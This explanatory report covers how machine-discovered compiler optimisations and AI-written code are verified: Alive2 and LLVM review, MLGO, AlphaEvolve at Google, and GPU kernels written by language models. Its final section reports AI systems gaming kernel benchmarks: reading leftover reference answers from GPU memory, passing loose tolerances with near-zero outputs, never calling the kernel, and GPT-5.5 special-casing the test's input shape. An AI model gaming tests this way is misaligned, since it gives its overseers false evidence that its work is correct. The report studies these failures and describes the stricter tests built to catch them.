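Some violations exposed disagreements about what the IR meant. LLVM's `select` instruction picks one of two values, and the manual was unclear about what happens if one of them is poison. At least five answers were possible, and different parts of the compiler relied on different ones. A proof was not much use until people agreed on one answer. Lopes and colleagues fixed code and contributed to eight patches to the manual.

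### What Alive2 leaves out

Alive2 unrolls loops a fixed number of times, so it misses any error that appears only after more iterations. It also limits the solver's time and memory, and sometimes gives no answer. The 2021 version skipped functions that used function pointers and supported only 54 of 258 special operations in the IR.

These limits matter much more for whole programs than for short rules. When Lopes and colleagues compiled the database SQLite, LLVM's optimisations changed about 12,200 functions, counting each change separately. Alive2 gave these results:

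| Result for SQLite | Function pairs |
|---|---|
| Proved correct | 2,314 |
| Violation found | 38 |
| Timed out | 2,102 |
| Out of memory | 100 |
| Unsupported feature | 7,543 |

In a test on 36 known LLVM bugs, chosen at random from other people's reports, Alive2 found 29. Five of the seven it missed involved a function call that changed a local variable of the calling function, which Alive2 assumed could not happen. Another needed about 65,000 loop iterations, and the last involved an infinite loop. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) describes a newer approach that combines language models with Lean.

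### What reviewers ask for

By 2021, more than 100 LLVM patches had used Alive2, according to slides by Lopes, Lee and colleagues. LLVM's *InstCombine contributor guide* now asks contributors to put at least one Alive2 proof in each pull request description. Anyone can open the proof on Alive2's website and rerun it. A draft of the guide quoted in Popov's *[llvm] [InstCombine] Add contributor guide (PR #79007)* (2024) promised faster approval to people who follow its rules.

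The proof should cover a general rule, not just one example. The guide gives the example of a rule that replaces x / C < x with x > 0. A proof for C = 123 succeeds, but it doesn't cover other constants, and the rule is wrong for C = 1. If x is 5, then 5 / 1 < 5 is false while 5 > 0 is true. A proof with C as a variable fails until the contributor adds the condition that C is not 1.

This proof covers two short functions in the pull request, not the C++ code that will apply the rule. A contributor could prove the rule for every C except 1 and then forget to exclude 1 in the C++. The guide therefore calls for negative tests, each of which breaks exactly one condition and checks that the compiler leaves the code unchanged.

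Contributors can still submit a proof that times out. The guide suggests first trying smaller integers, such as 8-bit ones, or telling Alive2 to ignore undefined inputs. Both simplify the check but leave some cases unchecked, so reviewers need to look at how a contributor obtained a proof as well as whether it succeeded.

A correct rule must also be useful. According to the guide, rules that don't help real code "provide negative value to the LLVM project", because they take up reviewers' time, complicate the compiler and slow down compilation. The guide doesn't require evidence for every rule, since the benefit is often obvious. But it says maintainers will probably reject optimisations for patterns found by a fuzzer, a program that generates random test code, unless there is evidence that the patterns matter in practice.

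LLVM uses some of its rules far more than others. In the Alive experiments, Lopes and colleagues compiled about a million lines of code with the 334 rules they had translated. Only 159 of the rules applied even once, and ten accounted for about 70 per cent of all uses.

Even a common rule may not help everywhere. Suppose it replaces two instructions with two faster ones, but another part of the program still needs the result of one of the originals. The compiler then has to keep that instruction, and the program ends up with three instructions instead of two. Contributors often have to add a check that nothing else uses the intermediate result. Alive2 can't detect that this check is missing, because the longer program is still correct.

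### From a discovered example to a rule

Souper is a superoptimizer for integer calculations in LLVM's IR. *Souper* (2017) reports that the tool found many optimizations LLVM lacked, and that people implemented some of them in LLVM by hand. Developers of Microsoft's C++ compiler could use the tool's suggestions too.

Maintainers couldn't simply copy Souper's output into InstCombine. *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* (2018) explains that each optimisation it finds applies only to one pattern of instructions, one set of constants and one size of number. Here is a replacement of this kind, where ^ means XOR and & keeps only the bits set in both numbers:

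```
((x ^ 173) & 94) ^ 57   ->   (x & 94) ^ 53
```

It is correct, but few programs will ever contain these three constants. The general rule is:

```
((x ^ A) & B) ^ C   ->   (x & B) ^ ((A & B) ^ C)
```

The compiler computes the last bracket in advance. Here 173 & 94 is 12, and 12 ^ 57 is 53. One general rule therefore replaces a huge number of specific ones, and a reviewer can see why it works.

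Finding the general rule can be harder than finding the example. Liao and colleagues quote an LLVM maintainer who wrote of one proposed rewrite, or fold, "I don't know how to generalize this specific fold." They built a system called LPG, in which a language model proposes more general versions and Alive2 checks them. LPG generalised 90 of 102 examples, including 74 of the 81 that involved only integers. Hydra, an earlier search program, generalised 35 of those 81. They posted LPG's generalisation of the maintainer's fold, and an LLVM maintainer agreed that it was correct and general.

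### How LLVM received a language model's discoveries

*LPO* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used language models to find the examples themselves. LPO takes short instruction sequences from programs that LLVM has already optimised, such as Linux and OpenSSL, and prompts a model to improve them. It discards suggestions that don't look promising and sends the rest to Alive2. If Alive2 finds a counterexample, LPO passes it back to the model for one more attempt.

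One of its discoveries concerned code that raised x to at least 1, doubled it, and then raised the result to at least 16. The first step is unnecessary because it only changes x when x is 0, and the last step turns the result into 16 in that case anyway.

Over eleven months of intermittent use, LPO found 62 missed optimisations that the team reported to LLVM:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Fixed in LLVM | 13 |
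| Confirmed but not yet fixed | 28 |
| Not confirmed | 14 |
| Duplicate of another report | 4 |
| Refused | 3 |

Only 13 of the 62, about a fifth, had led to changes in the compiler. Alive2 had approved the three refused proposals, but maintainers had other objections. A later stage of the compiler already handled one of them. Another would have prevented more valuable optimisations, because it changed code into a form that other rules didn't recognise or couldn't improve. The third was too specific to one application.

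To judge how useful a rule is, maintainers run a patched compiler on code from 240 real projects and see how much of its output changes. They also measure whether compilation takes longer. One accepted rule changed 2,476 files from 68 projects, while another changed six files from two projects. None of the accepted rules noticeably affected compilation time.

The patches didn't make programs noticeably faster. Xu and colleagues tested the ones most likely to matter on a standard set of benchmarks, and every difference was within 2 per cent, which could be measurement noise. Comparing two versions of LLVM a year apart gave a similar result. LLVM is so mature that a single new rule rarely has much effect, so even a small amount of reviewing may take more effort than the rule is worth.

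Other methods can find more valuable cases. The programme of SPLASH (2026), a programming conference, describes a search that uses the compiler's own analyses to detect missed optimisations. Developers patched or confirmed 20 of its 25 reports, and the patches sped up some affected programs by up to 12.96 per cent.

Finding candidate rewrites is now very cheap. LPO processed 5,000 instruction sequences with one of Google's cheaper models for about $5.40. At that price, processing all of the more than 800,000 sequences it had collected would cost under $900. Alive2 can reject incorrect suggestions automatically, but someone still has to generalise the correct ones, write the C++ and decide whether LLVM should keep the code.

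### Agents that write the whole patch

Language models can also write the C++, although LLVM's AI policy then applies to the patch. In *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 19 tasks based on optimisations that people had already added to InstCombine. The agents saw the original reports and parts of the contributor guide, but not the human patches.

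One report was about the lowest bit of 4 >> x, which shifts 4 to the right by x places. Because 4 is 100 in binary, that bit is 1 only when x is 2. The human developer wrote one rule for all powers of two and another for numbers such as 15, which is 1111 in binary. The lowest bit of 15 >> x is 1 whenever x is less than 4. OpenAI's Codex handled powers of two but not numbers like 15, and it recognised only one of LLVM's two kinds of right shift.

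Xu and colleagues tested the patches on many variations of the original examples, using Alive2 to check correctness and another tool to estimate speed. Claude Sonnet 4.6's patches avoided errors and slowdowns as well as the human patches did, but improved far fewer programs. Gemini 3 Flash's patches improved about as many programs as the human patches, but made somewhat more mistakes. Newer models have since replaced both, so these results probably understate what agents can do now. The agents' common mistakes included not checking whether anything else used an intermediate result, and writing rules that conflicted with existing ones. LLVM's ordinary tests often missed these mistakes.

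## Learned heuristics and evolved code inside Google: MLGO and AlphaEvolve

A mistake in one of LLVM's rewrite rules can make a correct program misbehave. Google has put machine-discovered code into production with much less risk of this, mostly by limiting it to decisions where every available option is correct. MLGO places a neural network whose reasoning nobody can read inside LLVM. AlphaEvolve, a later system, uses language models to write short rules that engineers can read. Both mainly replace heuristics, which are rules of thumb for problems too hard to solve exactly.

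### Decisions that can't make a program wrong

MLGO makes two kinds of decision. One is whether to inline a function, which means replacing a call to it with a copy of its body. This removes the overhead of the call and often lets the compiler simplify the copy, but every extra copy takes up space.

The other decision is which value to evict when the registers, the few storage slots inside a processor, are all full and the compiler needs one for another value. The program then stores the evicted value in memory and loads it back later. Evicting a value used in a busy loop slows the program but doesn't change the value.

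*MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the principle as replacing "heuristics, not semantics-preserving code". LLVM's ordinary code first checks whether inlining a call is allowed and follows any programmer's instruction to always or never inline a function. The network only decides whether to inline the remaining calls, and ordinary code then does the inlining. Even random decisions would produce a correct program, though perhaps a large or slow one.

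This guarantee holds only if the rest of the compiler is correct. An unusual inlining decision can expose a hidden bug in a later optimisation, and so can a change to a manual heuristic. Bad decisions could also make a file so large that later stages take too long to process it, so MLGO has a hard limit on growth in the number of instructions.

### Training the network

The first inlining network received 11 numbers about each call, including how many places call the function and how many of the arguments are constants. Ideally, its reward for inlining a call would be the number of bytes saved:

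size of caller before − size of caller after + size of the called function, if the compiler can now delete it

Suppose a 100-byte function calls a 40-byte function, and inlining makes the caller 125 bytes long. If nothing else calls the smaller function, the compiler can delete it and save 15 bytes. Otherwise, the program grows by 25 bytes.

LLVM generates the machine code after this decision, so these sizes aren't available yet. Trofin and colleagues therefore compared the size of each whole compiled file with its size under LLVM's manual heuristic. They first trained the network to imitate that heuristic, then rewarded changes that made files smaller.

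Google trained the networks on an internal search application with more than 28,000 separately compiled modules. The best network made the application's code 5.94 per cent smaller than LLVM's own setting for small code did, after about 150 hours of training with 488 compilations running in parallel. Another method needed only about 12 hours and 100 parallel compilations to make the code 4.95 per cent smaller.

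### Maintaining a network nobody can read

Trofin and colleagues chose not to make the network understandable. They thought a network could combine more properties of a program than a manual heuristic, which is limited by the need for people to maintain it.

The network still had to suit people who build software with LLVM. Trofin's *ML Guided Optimizations ('MLGO')* lists three requirements for a compiler: it must be correct, finish in reasonable time and always produce the same output from the same input and settings. Google therefore trains the network in advance and fixes its weights. The build process turns the network into ordinary machine code inside the compiler, which adds about 1 per cent to compilation time.

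LLVM's repository stored the structure of the first model as text and its weights as a binary file. A reviewer would learn nothing useful from comparing two versions of the weights line by line, so engineers have to judge a new model by measuring its results. Google gives its models release names, such as `inlining-Oz-v1.2`, to identify which one a compiler contains.

The compiler and the model can also change separately. According to LLVM's *Machine Learning* documentation, the compiler writes any input that an older model doesn't have to a spare buffer, which the model doesn't read. Developers can therefore add an input first and train a model to use it later. To remove an input, they must first train a model that doesn't need it.

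For retraining, LLVM has a tool that saves each module with its compiler settings, which is enough to recompile it to an identical file. The training is less repeatable because it includes random exploration, so a second run on the same modules would probably produce different weights.

Engineers can't fix a network's bad decision by editing a line of code, so Trofin and colleagues suggest adding the problem code to the training set and retraining. If that fails, engineers can look for a relevant program property missing from the network's inputs, and then ask a machine-learning specialist to change the training method.

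None of this helps a team that has to release software the same day. Its engineers can return to an earlier model or use the manual heuristic for the affected module. They can also train a special network for that module, which takes about a day on a powerful workstation. In 2021, Trofin and colleagues had little experience of such emergencies and based this advice on practice in other fields.

### Where MLGO runs and what it gains

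Google's Fuchsia operating system began using the inlining network around 2020, according to Trofin. Chrome on Android and some of Google's cloud infrastructure followed in 2022. That year Google also began using a register-allocation network for services such as Search and the database Bigtable. *Magellan*, a talk to LLVM developers by Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2025), adds Google's Search app for Android to the list.

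Qian and Trofin (2022), in *MLGO*, report these gains:

| Decision | Software | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Inlining | Several Google programs | 3–7% smaller |
| Inlining | Fuchsia's C++ code | 6.3% smaller |
| Register eviction | Large data-centre applications | 0.3–1.5% more queries per second |

In their 2022 slides, *Machine Learning Guided Optimizations (MLGO) in LLVM*, Doerfert, Hosek and colleagues give a higher figure for size, "up to 20%", but also warn that machine learning "is not a magical silver bullet".

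Trofin and colleagues retested their networks after four months of changes to both LLVM and the programs, and found that the savings had shrunk somewhat but were still worthwhile.

LLVM's maintainers accepted the code that runs these networks but kept the manual heuristic as the default. In the first version, people who wanted to use a model had to build LLVM with support for it and then select it with a flag. Building in a model also required part of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. LLVM's developers have been working on a replacement that needs no such outside software.

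### AlphaEvolve's loop

Google DeepMind, which had built AlphaDev, announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system that edits whole programs in any language. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator that runs a program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

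1. It takes some earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
2. A language model proposes an edit, as blocks of text to find and replace.
3. The evaluator scores the edited program, usually starting with cheap tests to eliminate bad candidates early.
4. AlphaEvolve adds the program and its scores to the database.

The database favours high scores but keeps some variety, so the search doesn't get stuck on one idea. The first version used two Gemini models, a fast one for most proposals and a stronger one for occasional better ones.

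A language model can also score the programs for simplicity. AlphaEvolve can add this score to the others or discard programs that are too complicated. Readability can therefore influence the search, so engineers don't have to judge it only at the end.

The evaluator matters more than anything else the engineer writes. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a mathematics paper whose experiments used AlphaEvolve, states that the system "optimizes whatever objective is measured by the harness". A faulty evaluator can reward worthless code, as happened with some GPU kernels written by language models.

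Even a correct evaluator can give misleading scores if it covers too few cases. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design about 2,500 classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The researchers typically began with a small run, found that results on data kept out of the search were worse than the scores being optimised, and looked for the cause before starting a larger run. They also trained each candidate several times with different random seeds to reduce the effect of a lucky seed.

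### A scheduling rule for Google's data centres

Borg assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while many of its processors are still idle, or the reverse. The remaining resources are then stranded, because no new job can use them. AlphaEvolve started from the scoring rule that Borg already used in production to limit this waste.

For each machine, let c be the job's CPU requirement divided by the machine's free CPU, and let m be the same fraction for memory. Novikov and colleagues published the evolved rule:

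score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Borg is more likely to choose a machine with a higher score, although it also considers other objectives. The last two terms add up to at least 2, and to exactly 2 only when c and m are equal, so the rule favours machines where the job would take the same share of free CPU and free memory. The first two terms favour machines with more room.

Here is how it would rank three machines for a job that needs 2 CPUs and 8 GB of memory:

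| Free before | c | m | Score | Free after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 CPUs, 64 GB | 0.125 | 0.125 | −2.25 | 14 CPUs, 56 GB |
| 4 CPUs, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 | 2 CPUs, 8 GB |
| 4 CPUs, 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.875 | 2 CPUs, 56 GB |

The last machine ranks lowest because the job would leave it with plenty of memory but only two CPUs, and some of that memory might be stranded.

A reviewer can check much of this in a few minutes. The published code calls the two fractions `cpu_residual` and `mem_residual`, which is misleading because they measure what the job would use, not what would remain. The formula also divides by zero if a job requests no CPU or no memory, so the surrounding code has to handle that case. Problems like these would be much harder to find in a neural network.

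Borg excludes machines that can't run a job before it applies the rule, so Google only had to establish whether the rule saved resources. AlphaEvolve's evaluator was a simulator that replayed historical snapshots of the jobs and capacity in Google's data centres. These snapshots preserve the oddities of real demand. *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* (2025) reports, for example, that Google's users tend to request more memory than they need.

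Google's engineers then tested the rule on recent data that the search had not used. It did better than the existing rule, so they deployed it across the fleet. Measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator and showed that the rule recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources. It had been in production for more than a year by May 2025, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announcement. Novikov and colleagues don't say who approved the rule or whether Google tried it on a few clusters first.

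Google says it chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural network, because the evolved rule performed better and engineers could understand it, debug it, predict its behaviour and deploy it easily. When jobs start going to the wrong machines, an engineer can calculate the rule's four terms by hand.

### A circuit for a TPU

AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit in the matrix multiplication unit of a TPU, Google's chip for machine learning. Engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits by editing the circuit's description in Verilog, a standard language for hardware design.

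For example, the sum of two 4-bit numbers is at most 30, which fits in five bits. If a circuit reserves six bits for the sum, the top bit is always zero and a designer can remove it. But if the designer removes a bit that is occasionally needed, the circuit will sometimes give wrong answers, and nobody can patch a chip's circuits after manufacture.

Here the search could not be confined to safe choices, so it could break something. Novikov and colleagues report that TPU designers confirmed the change was correct, and that the final proposal had to pass "robust verification methods". They don't name the methods, so it is unclear whether these included a formal equivalence check. Because the change was written in Verilog, the designers could review it as they would a colleague's.

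Google added the change to an upcoming TPU but published no measured saving in space or power. The synthesis tools, which turn Verilog into a network of logic gates, independently found the same simplification later in the design process, so the finished chip might have been the same without AlphaEvolve.

### A faster kernel for training Gemini

A kernel here is a routine written for a specialised chip such as a TPU. Matrix multiplication kernels divide large matrices into tiles small enough to fit in the chip's fast memory. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices with 128 × 128 tiles takes about 16.8 million reads of individual numbers from slower memory. Doubling the width and height of the tiles halves the number of reads, but the tiles then need four times the space and may not fit. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on details of the chip and the compiler.

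AlphaEvolve wrote a heuristic that chooses the tile size for an important kernel used to train Gemini. The kernel performs the same calculation at any tile size, although the size can change the order of the additions and therefore how the last digits are rounded.

Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from the kernel's real users. They used half as optimisation targets during the search, timing each candidate on real TPUs, and the other half to test whether the heuristic worked on new shapes. On average, it made the kernel 23 per cent faster than the experts' heuristic did, and it reduced Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. These figures are consistent if the kernel accounted for about 5 per cent of training time. Google put the heuristic into production.

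AlphaEvolve also saved engineers time, but Google's accounts differ on how much. Novikov and colleagues write that it reduced several months of work to days, while Google DeepMind wrote in its announcement, published at about the same time, that it reduced weeks of work to days.

In another experiment, AlphaEvolve edited compiler-generated code for FlashAttention, a fast method for a central calculation in language models. These edits could produce wrong results, so the evaluator compared every candidate with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the result was correct for all inputs. The final version ran 32 per cent faster than the original. Novikov and colleagues don't report that it went into production.

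### Replacing the network with readable code

Google has compared a neural network with evolved code for deciding which function calls a compiler should inline. In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write a C++ inlining rule to replace MLGO's network. They built each candidate rule into LLVM and used it to compile a search application, and the evaluator measured the size of the compiled program.

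The search started from a rule that never inlined anything. When limited to 38 measurements of the kind MLGO's network uses, it made the program 4.27 per cent smaller than LLVM's manual heuristic did. When allowed to use any information available in LLVM, it made the program 5.23 per cent smaller. Each search took a day and a half.

The team then had the language model write the logic and leave the numerical thresholds blank for a conventional tuning program to fill in. This reduced the share of invalid candidates from over 65 per cent to 13 per cent.

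On more than ten production programs, the evolved rule reduced size by an average of 8.79 per cent, compared with 8.52 per cent for the network Google was using. The results are nearly equal, and the network, which was about two years old, had not been retrained for the comparison.

The code's length matters more to reviewers. It has 143 lines, while the manual heuristic has 2,115. Its logic is also understandable. For instance, it readily inlines functions with only one caller, because the compiler can then delete the original. However, the manual heuristic also has to make programs fast, and Chen and colleagues caution that a rule that had to do everything the manual one does might not stay so short.

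Speed was indeed harder to improve. Searches from scratch with two Gemini models never beat LLVM's heuristic, even after about a week with the stronger model. A search with the stronger model beat the heuristic only when it started from the weaker model's best rule, and the gain was 0.61 per cent on a single benchmark, the Clang compiler.

For register allocation, AlphaEvolve found a rule that gives every value the same priority and comes within 0.15 per cent of LLVM's complicated rule on one large workload. Readers can see from this rule that much of the existing code may be unnecessary for that workload, which would not have been obvious from a neural network with similar performance.

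Chen and colleagues argue that the compiler's output stays correct whatever the evolved rule decides, because LLVM first checks whether inlining is allowed. A pull request from November 2025, Chen (2025), in *[llvm] [MLGO] Add EvolutionInlineAdvisor (PR #166386)*, proposed adding this arrangement to LLVM. AlphaEvolve is not allowed to edit the checks.

But the function in Chen's patch receives the call in a form it could modify, so an evolved C++ rule could in principle do more than return yes or no. It could alter the program it was examining or crash the compiler, which a network that only outputs a number can't do. Reviewers therefore need to read evolved rules to check that they only inspect the program, which is practical for 143 lines.

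The patch's one test also proves little. According to its comment, the compiler should not inline any functions by default, but the test only checks that three function names appear in the output. They would appear even if the compiler had inlined one of the functions.

In their 2025 talk, Chen and colleagues listed as an advantage over neural networks that engineers can "land the generated code as if manually-written". This would simplify maintenance, since engineers could fix a bad decision by editing the rule. But the code itself might not show that a machine wrote it, so later readers might not know unless the project recorded this separately.

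### Deployments reported in 2026

Google DeepMind's May 2026 *AlphaEvolve* update describes the system as a regular tool for designing TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, calls one of its circuits "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of TPUs. A counterintuitive circuit needs more checking than the removal of a few unused bits, but the update doesn't describe how engineers verified this one.

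AlphaEvolve also improved rules for cache replacement, which choose what to remove from fast storage when it is full. The search took two days, compared with months for earlier human work. This is another decision where mistakes mainly waste time, because a poor choice normally means fetching the data again.

In Google's database Spanner, AlphaEvolve changed the heuristics for compaction, the process of merging stored files. Each merge rewrites old data, so the database can eventually write many bytes for each byte it stores. The new heuristics reduced the ratio of bytes written to bytes stored by 20 per cent.

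Google DeepMind also reports that AlphaEvolve provided insights for compiler strategies that made software nearly 9 per cent smaller. This probably refers to the evolved inlining rule in *Magellan*. Google's existing network was almost as good, so replacing it with the evolved rule would make the software only about 0.3 per cent smaller.

Google began selling access to AlphaEvolve in a private preview in December 2025 and made it generally available in July 2026, according to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). Engineers at the payments company Klarna used it on a large machine-learning pipeline and report, in a statement published by Google Cloud, that it tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks and doubled the pipeline's throughput.

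### What outsiders can check

Almost all the evidence for these gains comes from Google or its customers. The 0.7 per cent saving in Borg depends on Google's fleet, job records and simulator, so nobody else can repeat the measurement. Outsiders can test the published formula on other data centres, but Google tailored it to its own workloads, so a failure elsewhere would not refute the original result. Outsiders also cannot repeat the measurements of Gemini's training time and Spanner's storage.

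MLGO is easier to examine because its compiler code is in LLVM's repository and Google's *Infrastructure for MLGO* includes the training tools. Trofin and colleagues also published a demonstration that trains a network on public code, and they describe the results as similar. *MLGOPerf*, by Ashouri, Elhoushi and colleagues at Huawei (2022), extended the method from code size to speed, which shows that people outside Google could at least build on it.

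The evidence for later improvements still comes partly from private measurements. *[RFC] Enhancing MLGO Inlining with IR2Vec Embeddings* proposes giving the network a richer description of each program and reports that this made internal programs up to a further 3.8 per cent smaller. In late 2025, developers on LLVM's forum were discussing an open evaluation of MLGO.

Other groups have rebuilt AlphaEvolve's loop. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists three open-source systems of this kind, including OpenEvolve, and *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) built on OpenEvolve to search for new mathematical constructions. These constructions are grids of zeros and ones, and anyone can easily check whether a grid contains a forbidden pattern. The results support Google's account of how the method works, but they can't confirm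 how much computing power it saves in Google's data centres.

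## GPU kernels written by language models, and the tests that passed wrong ones

AlphaEvolve's rule for the Gemini kernel only chose tile sizes, so a bad choice could slow the multiplication but not make its result wrong. A language model that writes a whole kernel also writes the arithmetic, so its mistakes can produce wrong results. Companies check such kernels mostly by differential testing against existing code. In February 2025, the Japanese start-up Sakana AI released more than 17,000 generated kernels that had passed such a test. Within days, it had to admit that some had passed without doing the computation.

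A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that performs thousands of calculations at once. Its kernels are programs for the individual steps of a neural network, such as multiplying two matrices. Training a large model or answering its users' questions means running the same kernels repeatedly on expensive chips. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, roughly estimates in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) that optimised kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year worldwide. METR also notes that engineers often earn thousands of dollars per kernel, while its AI agent spent at most $35 on a task. With o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, optimising a program paid for itself after an average of 27 hours' use on one GPU.

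### Answers that are almost equal

Most of these steps already have a slower version in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, so a tester can check a new kernel against it on random inputs. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a standard test for language models. It has 250 tasks, each a PyTorch program that the model must replace with a faster equivalent. Of these, 100 are single operations, 100 are short chains of operations, and 50 are whole neural networks.

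Two correct kernels rarely give exactly the same answer, because computers round floating-point numbers after each operation. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, and near 100,000,000 the available values are 8 apart. The order of the operations therefore matters:

```
(100,000,000 + 1) - 100,000,000  =  0
(100,000,000 - 100,000,000) + 1  =  1
```

To add up a million numbers, a GPU kernel splits them among many threads and then combines the subtotals. Another kernel may split them differently and get different last digits. A test for exact equality would reject almost every good kernel, so testers allow a tolerance. PyTorch's comparison function accepts an output if

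|output − reference| ≤ a + r × |reference|

Here r is the relative tolerance, which allows larger errors in larger numbers, and a is the absolute tolerance. Without a, the test would allow no rounding error when the correct answer is exactly zero. KernelBench originally set a to 0.01.

### How a kernel that returns only zeros can pass

Softmax is an operation that turns a list of scores into positive fractions that add up to 1. It replaces each score x with e^x and divides by the total. For 1,000 scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the total is about 1,718. Suppose a kernel skips all this and returns only zeros:

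| Score | Correct output | Kernel's output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00058 | 0 | 0.00058 |
| 0.5 | 0.00096 | 0 | 0.00096 |
| 1 | 0.00158 | 0 | 0.00158 |

The kernel returns only zeros, but it passes because every error is well below 0.01, and it runs much faster than a real softmax. An absolute tolerance of 0.00001 would catch it. With a million scores, however, the correct outputs are about 0.000001 and the zeros would pass again, so the tolerance has to suit the size of the outputs.

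Several KernelBench tasks had this weakness. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that all outputs lay between −0.01 and 0.01 in the softmax task, two normalisation tasks and a task that multiplies many numbers together. They used a tolerance of 0.00001 in their own tests. *The FM Agent* (2025) reports tightening KernelBench's tolerance to 0.0001 to reflect the demands of production. But a very tight tolerance can reject correct kernels. AI companies often use 16-bit numbers to save time, and a correct 16-bit kernel can differ from the reference by much more than 0.0001.

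### The AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana announced the AI CUDA Engineer on 20 February 2025. The system translated PyTorch programs into kernels for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, and then tried to speed them up. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop much like AlphaEvolve's. The system generated four new kernels at a time, and each prompt included up to five earlier correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest.

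Sakana AI claimed that its kernels ran common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). In the paper, the system had a median speedup of only 1.52× on the 186 of 250 KernelBench tasks where it matched or beat PyTorch.

Sakana had some warning of what could go wrong. Its researchers had thrown out some early results because the system was reusing answers from a previous PyTorch run. Six days before the announcement, METR had reported removing a suspiciously fast kernel that seemed to have taken the reference implementation's answer from recycled memory. METR had also removed 45 flawed tasks from KernelBench. Lange and colleagues cited METR's work but kept the tasks as they were and relied on their own checks of the fastest kernels.

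Because Sakana had published the kernels, other people could run them. A Twitter user called @main_horse tested some and found that the system had cheated. Sakana attributed this to a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let kernels avoid the correctness check. *Kevin* (2025), a paper about training a model to write kernels, describes a fault in KernelBench that fits this account and METR's. It works like this:

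1. The evaluation program runs the PyTorch reference, which writes the correct answer to a block of GPU memory.
2. PyTorch makes the block available for reuse without erasing it.
3. The generated kernel requests space for its output and receives the same block.
4. The kernel computes only part of the answer, or none of it.
5. The evaluation program reads the block, finds the correct answer there and passes the kernel.

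If the correct answer is 4, 7, 1, 9 and the kernel writes only the 4 and the 7, the 1 and the 9 are still in memory from the reference run. A tester can expose this by filling the memory with an impossible value before the kernel runs, so that the kernel returns 4, 7 and two impossible values.

By 24 February Sakana had published a statement that said it had strengthened its evaluation code and would revise the paper. The company said the system could also exploit flaws in the benchmark's tasks, and wrote, "We deeply apologize for our oversight to our readers." Its chief executive, David Ha, said the real gains were closer to 10 to 100 per cent, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

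A revised copy of the original paper credits @main_horse and reports the exploit in "a small percentage of cases", but still lists 186 tasks and 17,000 "verified" kernels. Sakana AI later replaced the announcement on its website with a summary of the follow-up paper from September 2025.

For that follow-up, Lange and colleagues ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speedup was 3.13x, but only 1.49x without the tasks they had flagged as flawed. They flagged more than 80 of the 200, mostly because a language model judged the PyTorch reference inefficient.

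Some of the lost speedup came from correct kernels. One ran 51 times as fast as a reference that multiplied a full matrix by a diagonal one, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The product can be computed by scaling each row by one number. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 17 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion for the full method. The kernel was a valid improvement on a badly written reference, but a competent programmer could have made the same improvement in one line of PyTorch.

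Another kernel was 124 times as fast because its task applied softmax to one number at a time. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so the kernel used that constant, which made the preceding convolution unnecessary. This was also mathematically correct, but useless for running a real network.

### Stricter tests

METR's filters had removed other tasks whose answers didn't depend on the input. One took the mean of a softmax, whose outputs add up to 1, so the mean of all n outputs is always 1/n. METR also excluded 17 solutions that used several CUDA streams, which are separate queues of work on a GPU, because a timer that measures only one queue can stop before the work in another has finished.

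Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's original announcement, *KernelBench*, described GPU programming as having "strong verification mechanisms". But a later revision, *KernelBench v0.1*, says that designing a score a model can't exploit is an open problem. The developers had seen models write a CUDA kernel and never call it, or have an existing library do the work. They now recommend that people inspect any kernel with a high score.

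The revision also made the tasks larger. KernelBench's task for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, had taken 0.013 milliseconds, so the time needed to start a kernel could hide any difference between a good kernel and a bad one. The new version takes about 7 milliseconds.

Maintainers can also check a kernel without a reference by comparing its measured time with the hardware's limit. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and Nvidia's H100 can do at most 990 trillion a second at the relevant precision, so the multiplication must take at least 0.138 milliseconds. A kernel that seems faster has either skipped some of the work or been timed incorrectly.

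These measures did not end the problem. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with the original random inputs, which all lay between 0 and 1. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged if the input had the same shape as the test's. This is correct when no number is negative, and it gave a reported speedup of 374 times. The kernel computed ReLU properly for any other shape, so testing more shapes would not have exposed the shortcut.

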